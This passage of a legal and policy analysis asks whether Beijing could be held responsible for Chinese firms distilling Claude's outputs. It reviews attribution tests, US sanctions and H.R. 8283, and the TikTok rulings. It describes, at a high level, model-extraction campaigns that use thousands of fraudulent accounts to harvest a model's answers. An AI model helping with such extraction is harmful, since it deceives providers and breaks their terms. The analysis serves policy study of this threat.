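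The International Court of Justice applied the same test in 2007 to the massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 Muslim men in July 1995. Belgrade had given the forces considerable support and paid some of their officers. According to the court's summary, Bosnia had to prove that Belgrade had effective control of each operation in which the violations occurred, or had given instructions for it, and Bosnia had not done so. The court asked for "fully conclusive" evidence because the charge was grave. It would probably accept somewhat weaker evidence in a dispute about copied answers.

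In 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, an extract published by the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT, explains that a military group's acts can count as a state's if the state has "overall control" of the group. The state must help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as pay for them, but it needn't order each one.

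The International Court of Justice declined to apply the looser "overall control" test to Srebrenica, as Cassese (2007) describes in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*. One of the court's judges disagreed, arguing in an opinion that the test suits crimes that a state and a group commit with a common purpose (International Court of Justice, 2007).

For distillation, the choice of test probably makes little difference. The Tadić judges reserved the looser test, overall control, for groups organised like an army. For individuals, or "a group that is not militarily organised", they required specific instructions from the state or its public approval afterwards. A company has a chain of command, so a lawyer could try to extend the looser test to it, but the judges' examples were military units and armed bands. The Communist Party's general power over DeepSeek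 would probably not meet either test.

Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for conduct if it later acknowledges it and adopts it as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini announced that the occupation would continue, and the International Court of Justice held that this made the occupation an act of Iran. Approval alone is not enough. China's Commerce Ministry has defended distillation as a neutral technique, but it has not claimed Moonshot's or Alibaba's campaigns as China's own.

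### One campaign under three sets of facts

Suppose a private company in Shanghai spends the spring using 5,000 accounts under false names to collect two million of Claude's answers about software flaws.

In the mildest version, a state security officer hears about the campaign in April and does nothing. The officer has given no instructions, so the campaign remains the company's act. China could be responsible only for failing to intervene, and only if it had a duty to intervene. Belgrade had such a duty over Srebrenica because the Genocide Convention requires states to try to prevent genocide. The court held that Belgrade had breached this duty because it had great influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and must have known of the serious risk. No comparable treaty requires a state to stop its companies from distilling foreign models. US agencies have alleged no more than this version, and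 they called the government's awareness only "likely".

Now suppose the company collects the answers in the spring and the officer buys them in July for 3 million yuan. The purchase is China's act, but the collection is still the company's, because a later payment can't be an instruction to collect. A secret purchase would also be a poor basis for attributing the collection to China under Article 11, which requires the state to adopt the conduct clearly. But if the officer adds that the bureau wants another million answers by September, and the company collects them, it does so on the state's instructions, and that collection counts as China's act.

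In the last version, the officer sent the company a list in February naming Claude, the skills to copy and a deadline. That makes the collection China's act, even if the bureau paid nothing and the company already wanted the answers for its own products.

The wording of such a list could decide the case. If the officer had asked only for a model that matched Claude at finding flaws, and the company had chosen to open false accounts, the campaign would probably remain private. According to the commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that someone will carry them out unlawfully. China's targets for catching up in AI are even less specific than that request. Nor would a list sent to this company make any other company's campaign China's act.

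### Would copying break an international rule?

Even with the February list, China would have committed a wrongful act only if the collection breached an international obligation. Breaking American fraud law would not be enough, nor would breaking Anthropic's terms of use, since even a state's breach of its own contract doesn't in itself violate international law.

The other possible legal claims are weak. States disagree about when a remote computer operation violates another country's sovereignty, and a claim would be hard to win if the campaign left Anthropic's servers working normally. The rule against intervening in another state's affairs requires coercion, and buying a model's answers is not coercive. World Trade Organization rules require members to protect trade secrets, but an answer that Anthropic sends to a customer is hardly secret, though the hidden reasoning behind it might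 be. International law does not generally prohibit peacetime spying.

The closest thing to a relevant promise is a September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer for commercial advantage. "Knowingly support" covers more than direction, so a bureau that regularly bought copied answers might break the agreement without directing the copying. But the agreement was a political commitment rather than a treaty, and the Chinese government would deny that distillation is theft.

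China would therefore probably not be in clear breach of international law even if it had directed the copying. A state that suffers a wrongful act may respond with countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be unlawful. Without a breach by China, the United States could use only lawful responses, but those include refusing to sell chips to a company.

### American measures that don't require state direction

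Most of the measures under discussion in Washington would punish companies for their actions, regardless of who asked for them. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article on the national security law site Just Security, proposes measures in three stages. The Commerce Department would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to its Entity List.

The president would then declare a national emergency over the misappropriation of American AI under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). An order under that law could stop American cloud companies from renting computing power for training to the three developers. It could also freeze the American assets of individual engineers and of the resellers who ran the accounts. If the copying continued, the government would freeze the developers' own assets and cut them off from American business.

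CNAS supports a similar sequence and points out a gap in the Entity List. The Commerce Department does not currently treat a model's answers delivered over the internet as a controlled item, so adding a company to the list might not stop an American provider from answering that company's prompts. An emergency order could forbid the service.

| American measure | What the government must show | Must a state have directed the copying? | Main weakness |
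| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe the company threatens US security or foreign policy | No | May not cover access to a model's answers |
| Emergency sanctions | A foreign threat serious enough for an emergency, then conduct covered by the order | No | Beijing may retaliate |
| Lists of Chinese military companies | Military status, or work in the defence or surveillance sector | No | Mainly restrict investment and Pentagon purchases |
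| Wire fraud and computer-crime charges | Deception, or access without authorisation | No | Defendants in China are out of reach |
| Trade-secret sanctions or charges | That the copied material was a trade secret | No | Courts have not settled whether a model's answers qualify |

Economic espionage charges come closest to being an exception, but they don't require an order from a foreign government either.

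Companies can also sue without showing that a state was involved. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. CNAS reports that the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. A judgment against defendants spread across these places would be hard to enforce.

The White House memorandum of April 2026 was much more cautious than these proposals. In it, the administration promised to share information, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Uren compares this approach to the methods that failed to stop two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft, and criticises the memorandum for leaving out tighter controls on chips.

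### The bill in Congress

The main bill on distillation before the U.S. Congress is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). As introduced, it would have the State Department identify foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks" and publish their names. A committee of agencies would then vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their assets.

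None of these penalties depends on an order from Beijing. The bill applies to an "entity of concern", which can be any company based in China or a few other countries, or one that such a company controls. A foreign organisation based elsewhere, such as a start-up in Paris, also qualifies if it attempts an extraction attack, and could then be put on the list.

The bill would allow officials to infer the purpose of a company's requests from their volume, coordination and how closely they match another model's development schedule. Volume and coordination are reasonable evidence that someone is collecting training data. A match with the schedule is much weaker evidence, because Chinese developers release models so often.

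The bill would also require officials to name any government agencies in China that had given the copiers "material assistance". Their report to Congress could have a secret annex but would otherwise have to be unclassified, so it could provide some of the evidence about the state's role that the public now lacks. The bill would allow penalties even if officials found no state involvement.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 April 2026 by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby (2026), a site that tracks legislation. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated in May that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031. At the end of June the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) endorsed the bill as a way to close a loophole in chip controls. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

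### What the courts accepted about TikTok

American courts have considered whether the government may act against a Chinese company because of what Beijing could make it do. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025, or the app would lose the services it needed to operate in the United States. The government argued that China could obtain Americans' data through TikTok and secretly influence what they saw there.

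The D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld the TikTok law that December. *DC Circuit Says the TikTok Ban Is Censorship, But Upholds It Anyway*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the government's concession that it "lacks specific intelligence" that China had coerced TikTok into manipulating content in the United States, or was doing so then. But the government predicted that ByteDance and TikTok "would try to comply" if Beijing asked, and the judges accepted that the government "need not wait for a risk to materialize".

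Besides Chinese law, the judges cited China's record of collecting Americans' data, TikTok's 170 million American users, and TikTok employees' disclosures about data reaching colleagues in China. The U.S. government also said that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands. The court wrote that the Cybersecurity Law requires companies to give the state "full access" to their data, but the statute's wording is narrower and requires technical support for the police and state security.

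A month later, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court also unanimously upheld the law. It based its decision on data collection. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Upholds Law That Threatens US TikTok Shutdown* (2025) quotes the Court's finding that TikTok's scale and "susceptibility to foreign adversary control" justified treating the app differently from others.

Neither court found that China had directed TikTok to do anything in the United States, so the rulings don't support the claim that Beijing directed the copying of Claude. They would help the U.S. government more if it wanted to restrict a Chinese AI company before the company had done anything wrong.

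### Acting on a risk without proof

The best argument for the courts' approach is that proof of coercion would probably come too late. Chinese law forbids companies to disclose secret intelligence requests, so even an honest company could not warn its American customers. If a government waited until it intercepted an order, China might already have copied the data. CNAS makes a similar argument about distillation, writing that policymakers "cannot wait for complete information".

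Critics reply that if judges accept such predictions, the government has little left to prove. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the government never properly substantiated the threat from TikTok. *What's Next After Court Upholds TikTok Ban*, from the conservative think tank AEI, also stresses how much the appeals judges deferred to the government, letting it infer what China would do with TikTok from what China had done elsewhere.

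The critics' worry is most serious if the U.S. government needs to show only that Beijing could compel a company, because Beijing could compel any company in China. A company also could not clear itself by behaving well. ByteDance's founder reportedly banned the distillation of rival models, but the ban did not reduce Beijing's power over the company, so keeping it would not help ByteDance avoid American restrictions based only on that power.

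The TikTok rulings did not go that far, because the judges also considered how much harm the app could do and what was known about its conduct. That standard makes sense for decisions about the future, such as whether a Chinese model may run inside an American power grid. The more damage a company could do, the less evidence the government should need that Beijing would use it.

American officials mostly don't need arguments about risk to justify acting against the distillation campaigns. If Anthropic's records are accurate, Moonshot used fraudulent accounts to access Claude, and the United States can penalise Moonshot for that without predicting what Beijing will do.

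### What a mistake would cost

If Washington wrongly concluded that Beijing had directed the copying, it might punish ministries that had ordered nothing. Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need and can't easily buy elsewhere. Just Security recommends reducing that danger by basing each penalty on documented conduct rather than on rivalry with China, and telling companies how to get it lifted. A false accusation would also make later accusations easier to dismiss, even true ones. In the United States, it could revive the suspicion of Chinese researchers that led to weak prosecutions under the China Initiative.

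The opposite mistake would be to treat a state operation as ordinary cheating by a company. The US government might sanction Moonshot to change its behaviour, only for a security bureau to give the same list of targets to another developer. American diplomats might ask Beijing to stop the copying and, in doing so, reveal to the officials running it which accounts Anthropic had found. Investigators might look mainly for large collections of programming answers and miss a small collection on a subject that only an intelligence service wanted.

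Penalties based on a company's conduct are less vulnerable to either mistake, because using false accounts is grounds for a penalty no matter who ordered it. But these penalties might not stop a state programme, because officials could move the work to new companies faster than the Commerce Department could list them.
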